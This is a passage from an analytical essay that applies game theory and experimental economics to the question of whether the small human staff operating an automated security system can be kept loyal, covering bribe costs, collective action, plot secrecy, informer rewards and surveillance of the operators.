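The result changes if the operators want to seize power for themselves, because they have to divide the prize. Let V be the value of controlling the state, and suppose that k conspirators split it equally and keep everyone else out. Each can then expect V/k, so the ruler's bill is

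(n − k + 1)V/k.

When 10 out of 30 must join, the ruler must make 21 payments of a tenth of V, or 2.1V in all. When 10,000 out of 30,000 must join, the ruler must make 20,001 payments of a ten-thousandth of V, or 2.0V. Group size has little effect on the total because a smaller group has fewer people to pay but a larger share for each conspirator. As in selectorate theory, the cost depends on a proportion, though here it is the proportion of the group that must join.

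For 30 operators, the two bills compare as follows.

| Number who must act together | Bill against a shared aim | Bill against a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30g | 30V |
| 5 | 26g | 5.2V |
| 10 | 21g | 2.1V |
| 15 | 16g | 1.07V |
| 16 | 15g | 0.94V |
| 20 | 11g | 0.55V |
| 30 | g | 0.03V |

If the bill is above V, complete safety would cost the ruler more than power is worth. With 30 operators, the bill falls below V only when at least 16 of them, more than half, must join to seize the system. If ten could seize it, the ruler cannot sensibly buy complete safety and must accept some risk or rely on something other than money.

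Automation can also lower the threshold. Suppose better software reduces the 30 operators to three, any one of whom could act alone. The ruler is then safer from protest, because buying enough operators to block a shared aim costs 3g instead of 21g, but more exposed to a coup, because blocking a seizure of power costs 3V instead of 2.1V.

Few rulers would insist on complete certainty. When the threshold is two or more, universal loyalty is a stable outcome even without bribes, and a ruler who trusts it to last can save the money. The table shows the cost of ruling out the other outcome.

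### Why identical operators get different pay

In the first example, 21 operators receive a bribe and nine receive nothing, although all 30 do the same job. This unequal treatment follows a principle from the economics of ordinary contracts. Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) studies separate offers made to many people when each person's decision affects what the others gain by accepting. If the proposer cannot rely on them to settle on the desired outcome, it can be worthwhile to divide and conquer by winning over some people with generous offers, after which the rest accept less.

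Eyal Winter (2004), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, found a similar result for teams. An employer can see only whether a joint project succeeds, and wants everyone working hard to be the only stable outcome. If each member's effort makes more difference when colleagues also work hard, the cheapest scheme pays every member a different amount, even when they are all identical.

In a simple example, two technicians are each responsible for one part of a system that works only if both parts work. A part always works if its technician looks after it, and works half the time if neglected. Looking after a part costs the technician $1,000 worth of effort, and both technicians get a bonus only if the whole system works.

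If a technician's colleague neglects the job, working hard raises the technician's chance of a bonus from 25 to 50 percent, which is worthwhile if the bonus is at least $4,000. If the colleague works hard, the same effort raises the chance from 50 to 100 percent, so $2,000 is enough. The ruler can therefore offer one technician slightly more than $4,000 and the other slightly more than $2,000, and tell them both about the two offers. The first will work hard whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will work hard too. This costs about $6,000 in total, compared with $8,000 if both were paid the higher bonus. If both were offered only the lower bonus, both might still neglect the job.

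A ruler who bribes operators pays them to refuse to join a plot, not for their effort, but the reasoning is much the same. Each operator who is certain to stay loyal makes joining less attractive to the others. The bills above are a simple application of this idea, and neither Segal nor Winter published them.

### Operators who do different jobs

The operators in the calculation are interchangeable, but those of a drone patrol or a police platform clearly are not. Suppose instead that the 30 work in three specialized teams of ten, and the system needs at least six people at work in each. Five members of the same team can then halt it, but twelve people spread evenly across the teams cannot. To rule out a stoppage, the ruler has to buy six members of every team, 18 people in all.

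A takeover is harder for the operators than a stoppage, because they need the system to work. They must recruit six people from each specialized team, so each of the 18 conspirators can expect only V/18. The ruler can prevent a takeover by buying five members of a single team, which costs about 0.28V, but has to guard every team to prevent a stoppage.

This protection assumes that operators outside the plot would stop working for the new rulers. But they might keep working for whoever gives the commands. In that case, the conspirators need only the people who hold the access rights, and bribing a few maintenance workers will not keep the ruler in power.

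### Side deals and open secrets

Unequal bribes are also much less effective when operators can make deals among themselves. Suppose that all 30 must join a seizure of power and the ruler has paid one of them V/30 to refuse. The other 29 can each give up a little of their share to offer that person twice the bribe, and still gain a lot from the seizure.

To prevent such deals, the ruler must pay every possible group of k operators at least as much in total as they could gain together. Guarding against a shared aim then costs 30g whatever the threshold. Guarding against a seizure of power costs nV/k, which is 3V when ten of the 30 must join and V when all of them must, so the cost never falls below the value of the prize. A high threshold therefore saves the ruler much less if the operators can bargain as one body, and the cost of buying a small group depends partly on how well it can organize.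 Thirty colleagues might manage to bargain this way if they trust one another's promises, but 30,000 police officers probably could not.

The ruler also has to control what the operators know about the bribes. The nine unpaid operators give up on a plot only because they know that enough of their colleagues have taken the ruler's money, so completely secret bribes would not deter them. But if names and amounts get out, the unpaid operators can demand as much as colleagues who do the same work. When the plotters share an aim, equal pay would raise the ruler's cost from 21g to 30g if ten must act together, and from g to 30g if all must. Plotters would also learn whom they have to outbid. Ideally, the ruler would let the operators know how many of them have taken the money but not which ones. That is hard to arrange among 30 people who work together every day and can see when a colleague buys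 a new house.

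## Whether small groups organize more easily than large ones

Thirty operators can outbid the ruler for a colleague's loyalty, or stop the system, only if they act as a group. The usual reason for expecting this of 30 people but not of 100,000 comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that the members of a large group will not work together to advance a common interest unless someone forces them to help or rewards them individually for it. Contrary to what social scientists had commonly assumed, he thought this was true even if the members are rational and agree completely about what they want. Small groups sometimes manage to work together without force or individual rewards.

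### Olson's argument

The argument starts from how much of a shared benefit each member receives. Suppose that a group can obtain something worth $1,000,000 in total, that obtaining it costs $50,000, and that every member gets an equal share no matter who pays. In a group of 10, each share is worth $100,000. Any member would come out $50,000 ahead by paying the whole cost alone, so somebody probably will. In a group of 1,000, each share is worth $1,000, and nobody will spend $50,000 to get that. The dividing line is at 20 members, where a share is worth exactly what the benefit costs. In general, it pays a member to act alone if

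member's share of the benefit > total cost / total benefit,

which in this example means a share of more than 5 percent.

Unequal stakes make action more likely. If one of the 1,000 members received 6 percent of the benefit, that person would still gain $10,000 after paying the whole cost, and the other 999 would get their shares free. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

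Even small groups usually do less than would be best for them. A member of a group of 10 gets only a tenth of the benefit from each extra dollar they spend, so they stop spending once an extra dollar brings the group less than $10. The group would do better if spending continued until an extra dollar brought it less than $1.

If no member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, whether the group can organize depends largely on whether members notice when someone stops contributing. Suppose 25 people share the $1,000,000 benefit and split its cost, at $2,000 each. If one stops paying, each of the others must pay $83 more. They may well notice and stop paying too, and that prospect gives the first person a reason to keep paying. If 1,000 people split the same cost and one stops, each of the others pays only five cents more.

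Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to act alone, and he expects such a group to get what it wants. A group is intermediate if nobody gains that much but members notice whether others contribute. It may succeed, but only with some coordination. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so nobody has a reason to contribute.

A latent group can act only with selective incentives, which reward or punish individuals depending on whether they contribute. States, for example, punish people who don't pay taxes, and Olson points out that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary gifts, however patriotic its citizens. Social pressure is another selective incentive, since friends can shun someone who leaves the work to them. It works mostly among people who meet face to face, so it is usually available only to small groups. Large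 groups also need more organizing, which takes time and money before they achieve anything.

Large groups made up of many small ones are an exception, because each small group can put pressure on its own members. An army or a police force is arguably such a group. Officers who patrol together know one another as well as any two engineers do, so the difference in size between 100,000 police and 30 operators matters less than it first appears.

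Olson's evidence suggests that small groups organize more easily than large ones, but does not prove it. In one study of a bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. American trade unions first appeared in small workplaces such as printing shops, and the large steel and car factories were among the last to organize. But a bank may deliberately give decisions to small committees, and printers differed from steelworkers in more than workplace size. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005) reports that Olson's theory has poor empirical support in studies of business lobbying, where it should work best.

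### Who shares in the benefit

In Olson's argument, each member's share of a benefit shrinks as the group grows. This is true of the spoils of a seizure of power, but not of the end of a repressive policy, because one person's freedom from arrest takes nothing away from anyone else's. If a stoppage ends such a policy, an operator therefore gains as much in a large team as in a small one.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell raised this as a general objection to Olson. They argued that larger groups are at a disadvantage only if a benefit costs more to provide when more people share it. Their example is a university department whose members share $500 computer terminals and need one for every two people. In a department of 10, someone who buys a terminal gets a tenth of the access they want, so the purchase is worthwhile only if they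 value full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, they get a hundredth, and the threshold rises to $50,000.

A bridge, by contrast, costs the same however many people cross it. Larger groups are more likely to provide benefits of this kind because they contain more people with unusually high interest and resources. Suppose one person in 100 is willing and able to pay for a computer network connection that everyone can then use. A group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 has close to a 100 percent chance.

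A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, users of a computer centre want to raise $125, and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give $5, 25 people are needed. If a few would give much more than most, the money can come from the 15 most generous people in a group of 100, the nine most generous in a group of 1,000, or the seven most generous in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell also cite studies which found that American riots in the 1960s were more likely where the black population was larger, and campus protests where the student body was larger.

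By the same arithmetic, a larger force is more likely to include someone who would defy the ruler whatever the danger, but more people usually have to act for a revolt to succeed. If one person in 100 is that defiant, there is only a 26 percent chance that a group of 30 operators includes one, while 100,000 police include about 1,000. Yet one defiant operator might stop the system, whereas 1,000 defiant officers out of 100,000 may change little. Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that large groups are at a disadvantage when the contribution required grows with group size.

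Chance also matters more in small groups. Suppose that a third of the staff must act and that each person independently has a 20 percent chance of being willing. At least 10 of 30 operators will be willing about 6 percent of the time, but at least 10,000 of 30,000 police will practically never be. If each person's chance is 40 percent, enough police will practically always be willing, but enough operators will be willing only 82 percent of the time. A small staff is therefore harder for the ruler to predict, even if nobody organizes it.

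### Plots with a prize to divide

Olson treats groups that compete for a limited benefit as a separate case, such as companies that agree to produce less in order to raise prices. Each company wants as few rivals as possible, but the agreement works only if nearly all of them join, because one company that keeps producing can take the gains for itself. Any of them can therefore demand most of the profit in return for joining. Operators who plan to take power are in much the same position if they need the one colleague who controls the ruler's command keys.

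Olson also gives an example of a private prize discouraging free-riding. Ordinary shareholders rarely try to remove bad managers, because most of the gain would go to other shareholders. Most attempts to overthrow management come from people who want to run the company themselves.

In 2001 the economists Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that a larger group can have the advantage even when its members must divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A member of a group of N people who wins receives

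λP + (1 − λ)M/N,

where P is a public benefit that each member enjoys in full, M is a private prize that they divide equally, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the public part. Each member chooses how much effort to make, taking everyone else's effort as given.

The result depends on how fast the cost of extra effort rises. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of one more hour goes up when a member works 1 percent longer. If every hour costs the same, α is 0. If total cost rises with the square of the hours worked, α is 1, and if it rises with the cube, α is 2. A larger group is more likely to win if

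α > 1 − θ,

where θ is the public part's share of what a member stands to gain. For a purely private prize θ is 0, so α must be greater than 1.

Suppose 10 operators and 40 palace guards compete to succeed a fallen ruler, and each person's effort counts equally. In the model, the guards have the following chances of winning.

| Total cost of effort | Purely private prize | Purely public prize |
|---|---|---|
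| Rises in proportion to effort | 20% | 50% |
| Rises with its square | 50% | 67% |
| Rises with its cube | 61% | 72% |

The guards do better in the lower rows because each of them does less. When each additional unit of effort is much harder than the last, 40 small contributions are a smaller total burden than 10 large ones.

Esteban and Ray think each additional contribution is normally harder to make than the last, especially when people contribute time, since a day has only 24 hours. The difficulty grows more slowly for people who contribute money and can borrow it easily. Danger probably rises steeply for the few who do most of a plot's work, which favours spreading the work over more people. But many tasks cannot be divided. For example, an operator either hands over a password or keeps it, and forty people without access cannot replace one who has it.

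In the same model, when the prize is purely private, members of larger groups can expect less for themselves, even if their group is more likely to win. Plotters who could succeed with 10 people therefore have reason not to invite another 30.

### Asking who is willing

In *Organizing for Collective Action*, the economists Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) treat organizing as a problem of communication. They consider a group of n people that succeeds if at least k of them act. Success is worth the same to every member. Anyone who acts gives something up, but the amount differs from person to person, and each person knows only their own.

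Without communication, people act only if what they would lose by acting is less than the value of success multiplied by the chance that their help is decisive. Their help is decisive when exactly k − 1 others act, where k is the number of people needed. In a large group, the chance of being decisive is usually tiny. As the group grows, success becomes almost certain if k grows more slowly than n to the power of two thirds, where n is the size of the group, but if k grows faster than that, nobody acts once the group passes a certain size. Since n to the power of two thirds is 100 in a group of 1,000 and 10,000 in a group of a million, the required share of the group would have to shrink from about a tenth to a hundredth.

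An organizer can improve on this without paying or forcing anyone. Suppose a community needs three of its 10 members to give up an afternoon. Success is worth 0.5 to each member, and giving up the afternoon is a loss of between 0 and 1, depending on the member. The organizer could pick three people at random. Everyone would like this plan in advance, because each has only a 30 percent chance of being picked, but anyone picked who would lose more than 0.5 will refuse when the time comes.

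Asking first who is willing works better. If at least three people volunteer, the organizer picks three of them at random, and if fewer do, nobody acts. Volunteers then never waste their effort, and each person picked knows that the plan will fail without them. Battaglini and Palfrey show that in large groups, no other scheme that relies on honest answers and voluntary action does much better. In several laboratory experiments, participants who could talk before contributing came up with similar arrangements themselves.

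In one numerical example, success is worth 0.8, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the number of people needed to succeed rises from 18 in a group of 200 to about 500 in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more never succeed without an organizer. With an organizer, groups of more than 10,000 succeed over 20 percent of the time.

The same equations can describe operators. Suppose a third of them must act to succeed, and the benefit and costs are the same as in that example. Thirty operators who do not communicate will never act, but if someone asks for volunteers, they succeed about 37 percent of the time. Even with such a request, a group of 300 succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, and a group of 30,000 almost never does.

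Free-riding accounts for most of these failures. About 80 percent of the operators would gain by acting if the plan depended on them, and if all of them volunteered, the plan would almost always go ahead. Only about 29 percent volunteer. The others who would gain pretend to be unwilling and hope the organizer will find enough people without them. So in this model, a small group suffers less from free-riding than a large one, but still suffers badly.

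### Free-riding in experiments

These predictions assume that people weigh their chance of being decisive, but experiments suggest that many do not. In the standard design, each participant receives some money and can keep it or put it in a common account, which pays every member of the group a fixed fraction of each dollar contributed. If the fraction is 0.3, someone who puts in a dollar gets 30 cents back and loses 70 cents. The group receives $1.20 in total if it has four members and $30 if it has 100. A purely selfish person contributes nothing in either case.

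Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from that of the fraction of a contribution that each member gets back. Larger groups did worse when this fraction fell as the group grew, but size alone had no harmful effect. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. According to a summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible result than groups of 4 and 10 when the fraction was 0.3. When it was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

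In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Joachim Weimann and colleagues similarly found that groups of up to 100 people provided the common benefit much as small groups did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. In large groups, though, small changes in the fraction strongly affected contributions. They suggest that people respond to how obvious the advantages of cooperating are. That would also help explain the 1994 results, because at a fixed fraction the possible gain from cooperating is much larger in a group of 100 than in a group of four.

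The experiments with a fixed fraction are the better comparison for operators with a shared aim, because each operator gains as much from the end of a hated policy in a large team as in a small one. These experiments give little reason to expect that 30 operators will free-ride less than 30,000 just because there are fewer of them. But the experiments mostly involve small sums and people who cannot shun one another. Operators who eat lunch together every day may shame a colleague into taking part, as Olson expected of small groups.

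### Coordination in experiments

Size makes a much clearer difference when people want to cooperate but are unsure of one another. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). Each participant chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Participants earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

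Nobody can free-ride in this game, because a person who expects all the others to choose 7 earns most by choosing 7 too. Yet in groups of 14 to 16 people who played 10 rounds, choices fell, and by the last round 72 percent chose 1. Nearly all pairs who stayed together ended up choosing 7. People whose partners changed each round did less well, so familiarity seems to matter as well as size. When the experimenters removed the charge for choosing a high number, almost everyone in the large groups chose 7, because they no longer lost anything if others chose a lower number.

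Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what other players will do. This uncertainty is worse in larger groups. Someone choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will. In a pair, that means being at least 50 percent sure of the other person. If players choose independently, each must be about 95 percent sure of every other player in a group of 15, and almost 98 percent sure in a group of 30.

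Those figures apply to plots that need everybody. If only 10 of 30 operators must act, and failure would hurt an operator as much as success would help, it is worth joining once each colleague seems about 30 percent likely to join. For 10,000 out of 30,000 enforcers the figure is 33 percent, which is hardly different. In a plot that needs only part of the group, small numbers therefore help mainly because they make it easier to find out what people will do. An operator can sound out nine colleagues in a week, but no police officer can sound out 9,999. (Each of those conversations is also a chance for someone to report the plot.)

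### Coordination or free-riding

Olson explained the weakness of large groups mainly by free-riding, but he also quoted the philosopher David Hume on a second reason. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because "it is easy for them to know each other's mind", while a thousand people would struggle even to settle on a plan. The experiments support Hume's point about knowing each other's mind better than the idea that small groups free-ride less.

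Operators who want to seize power mostly face a coordination problem, because anyone who stays out gets no share. Whether the same is true of a stoppage depends on how many operators are willing to join. If 10 must act and only 10 would ever consider it, each is indispensable and needs only to be sure of the others. If 25 would consider it, each can hope that others will take the risk. An organizer can prevent this by choosing ten people and telling each of them that the plan depends on all ten. A petition that stays unpublished until enough people have signed works similarly. Both methods are much easier with 30 people than with 30,000, provided that enough of them admit to being willing. Somebody still has to take the risk of asking, which benefits all the others.

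A small group no longer has an advantage when any one member can stop the system alone. Members then don't need to coordinate, and the only obstacle is free-riding. With the same benefit and costs as before, and no communication, Battaglini and Palfrey's equations give a 91 percent chance that at least one of 30 such operators acts. With three operators, the chance is 72 percent. Each of the three is more likely to act than each of the 30, but there are far fewer of them. A ruler who fears lone saboteurs is therefore somewhat safer after cutting the staff from 30 to three, even if each of the three knows exactly what the others think.

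## Plotting under surveillance

The lobbies and trade unions Olson studied could recruit openly, and people who joined one that failed lost little more than their dues. Operators who want to stop a ruler usually have to recruit in secret, and those who join a failed plot may lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives. So someone who would gladly take part in a stoppage sure to succeed may refuse to join one that will only probably succeed.

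### How sure a plotter must be

Suppose that joining a plot gives an operator a gain b if it succeeds and a loss c if it fails, while staying out gives them neither. If the plot succeeds with probability P, joining is worth Pb − (1 − P)c on average. This is positive only if

P > c/(b + c).

The plot must have more than a 50 percent chance of success when the loss equals the gain, and more than a 90 percent chance when the loss is nine times the gain.

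The gain b includes only what the operator would miss by staying out. If a stoppage would succeed anyway, b is close to zero, so even a small risk of punishment is a reason to stay out. b is much larger when joining would give the operator a share in seized power.

Harsh punishment is a bigger obstacle for a small group than for a large one. In the earlier example of a plot that needs 10 of 30 operators, each colleague had to seem about 30 percent likely to join when the loss from failure equaled the gain from success. If the loss is nine times the gain, the figure rises to about 41 percent. For a plot that needs 10,000 of 30,000 enforcers, it rises only from 33 to 34 percent, because chance averages out in a force that large.

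### Keeping the plot secret

Small groups have a much clearer advantage in secrecy. Plotters have to ask people whether they are willing to join, and anyone they ask may go to the ruler. If each person approached informs with probability p, and each decides independently, plotters who approach n people keep their secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People approached | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
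|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 18 | 83% | 40% | 2% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | almost 0% |

Operators who need a 90 percent chance of success will not join a plot that has only a 60 percent chance of staying secret, even if every member is sure to act. At p = 0.05, approaching more than two people lowers the chance of secrecy below 90 percent. The organizer also has to approach more people than he recruits. If half the staff are willing, recruiting nine means approaching about 18.

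Organizers who approached 10,000 police officers would have a 90 percent chance of secrecy only if p, the chance that any one officer informs, were about one in 95,000. A force of that size might join an open revolt, but its members cannot plan a secret one by asking around.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied a similar formula to three real cases to estimate how often people reveal secrets. The cases were PRISM, an American internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment for syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from four to about 250 leaks per million people per year. Even at the higher rate, a group of 50 would have only about a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year.

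These estimates are deliberately low, because Grimes counted everyone who might have known. For PRISM, that meant the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000. The people in these cases were also keeping their employer's secrets, and revealing them could end a career. An operator who reveals a plot helps the employer, so p is probably far higher for a plot.

### Friends, accomplices and cells

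Independence means that knowing whether one operator would inform doesn't help predict whether another would. This is unlikely in a team whose members share friendships and grievances. Suppose that in half of all teams nobody would ever inform, and in the other half each person informs with probability 0.10. The average is still 0.05, but plotters who approach 10 people keep their plot secret with probability 0.67 instead of 0.60. For 50 people, the probability is 0.50 instead of 0.08. Plotters do even better if they can tell which kind of team they are in.

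Criminals face the same problem of trust. *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, a study of corruption, lists several ways partners solve it, including kinship, friendship, fear of a bad reputation and deliberately giving each other compromising material. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes a similar idea from the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Two people who know about each other's violent acts can each ruin the other, so both have a reason to keep their word.

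Operators who have falsified a log together have this kind of hold on each other. But shared guilt can also tie them to the ruler. If they have helped run a brutal system, they may expect the next government to put them on trial, so they have less to gain from a successful plot.

Conspirators who know about one another are also easier to catch. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) model this trade-off in *How to Organize Crime*. Members of a secret organization cooperate better when they hold incriminating information about one another, but if the authorities catch one member, they also catch everyone that member has information about. When the authorities watch everyone equally, the members do best to share no information or to share it only within separate pairs.

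In an example with four members, two each have a 25 percent chance of detection. If the other two each have a chance of at most about 44 percent, the best structure is two separate pairs. If their chance is higher, the riskier members should each confide in one of the safer two, who then become the centre of the organization.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that if equal surveillance would lead the members to form pairs, the authorities can do better by leaving one member entirely unwatched. The others then organize around that person and cooperate less well than they would in pairs. A ruler might hesitate to leave someone who holds the command keys unwatched.

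Pairs are not much use for a stoppage that needs ten people, because all ten have to stop on the same day and five pairs that do not know of one another cannot agree on a date.

### Paying for betrayal

A ruler can raise p by offering informers a reward r. Someone who hears of a plot can then report it for a certain gain, so joining is the better choice only if

P > (c + r)/(b + c).

If a plotter would lose nine times as much from failure as he would gain from success, a reward for reporting worth half that gain raises the chance of success he requires from 90 to 95 percent. Once the reward is as large as the gain, a purely selfish operator prefers to report even a plot that is certain to succeed. The ruler also pays only when somebody reports. In the earlier example, buying enough loyalty to rule out a stoppage by ten of 30 operators cost 21 times what each plotter would gain. A promised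 reward only has to equal one plotter's gain, provided the operators expect the ruler to pay it.

Experiments on price-fixing offer some evidence on whether people respond this way. Firms in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high, so they also depend on one another's silence. Many countries therefore have leniency programmes, which reduce the fine for a member that confesses.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play firms in competing pairs. Each pair could form a cartel by discussing prices. Except where cartels were legal, an undiscovered cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection each round. If it was detected, each member was fined 200 points, two and a half times the most a member could gain from one round of perfect collusion. Participants could also report the cartel before or after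 seeing their partner's price. Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid no fine, and under the reward rule that member also received the partner's 200-point fine.

| Rule | Pairs in a cartel in an average round | Cartels reported by a member each round |
|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96% | not possible |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% |
| Reward | 23% | 94% |

Under the reward rule, participants reported 118 of 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Participants were also slow to trust each other again after a betrayal. Under fines alone, close to 40 percent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately, but under leniency, pairs almost never formed a new cartel after one member had reported the other.

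Rewards were no better than leniency at deterring people from starting a cartel. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that many participants started one just to collect the reward at their partner's expense. Operators could do the same by proposing a plot and then reporting whoever agreed. The ruler would then pay for plots that would not otherwise have existed, and any operator who received a genuine invitation would have reason to suspect a trap.

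The threat of being informed on can also hold a group together. *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2003) points out that cartel members can punish each other by informing. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, participants who faced fines without leniency reported a partner who had cheated on price in 29 percent of cases, even though they had to pay the fine too. In the Rome sessions, cartels charged higher prices when members could report each other. A ruler who punishes informers along with the other plotters therefore gives them a way to enforce their agreement.

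Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata (2009), in *Group size effects on cartel formation*, compared cartels of two and seven people and found that the larger ones broke up more often, which agrees with the secrecy calculation. Rewards again had a large effect. But we can learn little about friends from experiments like these. The participants in Stockholm and Rome played for about 25 euros and were anonymous, so they didn't have to face a colleague they had betrayed.

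### What surveillance of the staff costs

Rewarding informers can make a ruler's technical staff more obedient, but it can also make the system they work on less reliable. An engineer who fears that colleagues are looking for something to report may hide mistakes and avoid asking for help.

Keeping teams apart makes it harder for operators to learn whom they could approach about a plot. It also slows repairs, because a fault may involve the cameras, the database and the drones, and no team can trace it alone. Staff who know only one part of the system cannot cover for absent colleagues on other teams. Separation does little to prevent a stoppage if a single team can halt the whole system.

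Software can record every command and scan every message between operators. Suppose each attempt to recruit someone into a plot has a 5 percent chance of producing an informer and, independently, a 10 percent chance of being flagged by the software. A plot that approaches 10 people stays secret 21 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the software.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly flags each of 30 operators once every two years, while a real plot arises once a decade. The ruler then gets 150 false alarms for every real plot. Dismissing everyone flagged would mean replacing 15 people a year, half the staff, and some of them may be specialists who are very hard to replace. Ignoring most alarms would keep the staff but might miss the real plot. Careful investigation avoids both mistakes, but it takes time and needs investigators who understand the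 operators' work.

Close monitoring also makes people cautious. During an uprising, an engineer may need to enter an unusual command within minutes, and might hesitate if unusual commands lead to interrogation. Requiring a colleague's approval for each command makes sabotage harder but also causes delay.

### Who monitors the monitors

Somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious, read the alerts and keep the monitoring software running. A monitor with enough access can protect a plot by deleting an alert or get rid of a rival by inventing one. The system cannot be trusted without these people, so they are operators too, and there are fewer of them than the operators they watch. A second team watching the monitors would have the same powers over them and present the same problem.

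A ruler can make the monitors harder to corrupt by having three of them work separately and report to the ruler in person. Plotters must then win over all three. If they have an independent 20 percent chance with each monitor, they succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But the monitors may well share grievances, which would raise the chance. The ruler also has to review three sets of reports, including false alarms, and know enough about the system to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

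Few rulers have the time or expertise to read the reports themselves. They could give the job to a relative or an old friend, who may be loyal but not competent. They could also use an AI system, but then whoever can change its instructions has the power the monitors had.

### Acting without talking

Operators who cannot safely talk can still act together if each draws the same conclusion from what they see. Economists study this with regime-change models, in which each person has a private and slightly inaccurate impression of the ruler's strength. An operator might notice, for example, how slowly the guards responded to the last alarm. Signs of weakness suggest both that a revolt would need fewer people and that colleagues have probably noticed something similar.

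Here, the ruler's strength means the share of people who must act to bring the ruler down. If everyone knew it exactly, there would often be two stable outcomes: everyone joins or nobody does. When each person has only a private impression of it, there is one stable outcome, in which each person joins if the ruler looks weaker than a certain cutoff and otherwise does nothing.

The cutoff is easy to find when impressions are almost exact. A person right at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have a slightly more or slightly less encouraging impression, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. If success takes a share s of the group, the chance that enough people join is therefore 1 − s. Setting this equal to c/(b + c), the chance of success at which joining just becomes worthwhile, gives

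s = b/(b + c).

If the loss equals the gain, the ruler falls whenever half the group or less would be enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, the ruler falls only if a tenth would be enough. A somewhat stronger ruler survives even if everyone would gain by acting together and nobody wants to free-ride.

People committed to acting no matter what make others more willing to join. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, show this in a model where citizens know how many committed people there are. If people join only when they see at least a 90 percent chance of success, and nobody is committed, the ruler falls only if no more than a tenth of the group is needed to overthrow the ruler. By their equations, if a tenth of the group is committed, the ruler falls whenever no more than 19 percent is needed. Among 30 operators, a tenth is only three people,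 but their colleagues have to know about them without the ruler finding out.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a model of this kind to coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 had at least one coup attempt, and 45 percent of those counted as successes. The model treats the gain from a coup and the strength of the regime separately. Higher incomes, faster growth, longer-lasting regimes and more democracy were all associated with a lower estimated gain, and so with fewer attempts.

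Their data also show a link between participation and success. Baker and colleagues assumed that coups labelled conspiracies had little support and that those labelled popular had a lot. All 198 conspiracies failed, while 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. The labels probably exaggerate the difference, because a plot that the authorities expose before anyone acts is more likely to be labelled a conspiracy.

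In Baker and colleagues' estimates, measures to protect rulers against coups were associated with weaker regimes. They suggest that rulers in danger adopt more of these measures, so the result does not show that the measures backfire. Better information hardly changed the estimated number of coups or their success rate, but it reduced the already small number of widely supported coups that failed.

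These results call for some caution because, in the model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the average gain is positive, so a strong regime can defeat plotters but not deter them. Baker and colleagues also note that laboratory experiments have given this type of theory only limited support.

Their model also cannot show whether small groups have an advantage. It treats the potential plotters as a continuum, an infinite number of people whose individual choices have no effect, so only the share who join matters. Applying the same reasoning to a group of definite size suggests that the advantage is slight. If the loss is nine times the gain, a revolt is borderline when it needs four of 30 operators (13 percent) or 3,001 of 30,000 enforcers (10 percent). Operators who cannot talk to one another therefore lose most of the benefit of being a small group.

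### Protest as a signal to insiders

A street protest is something all the operators can see at once. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models citizens deciding whether to protest and elite members deciding whether to attempt a coup against the same leader. Each citizen knows a little about how weak the leader is, and a large protest combines what many of them know. Elite members who see it learn that the leader may be weak. They also learn that other members have seen it and are therefore more likely to attempt a coup.

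Because protest is public, insiders react to it more strongly than the information it provides would justify on its own. Casper and Tyson found a stronger link between protests and coups in countries with free media, where more people can be sure that others have heard the news.

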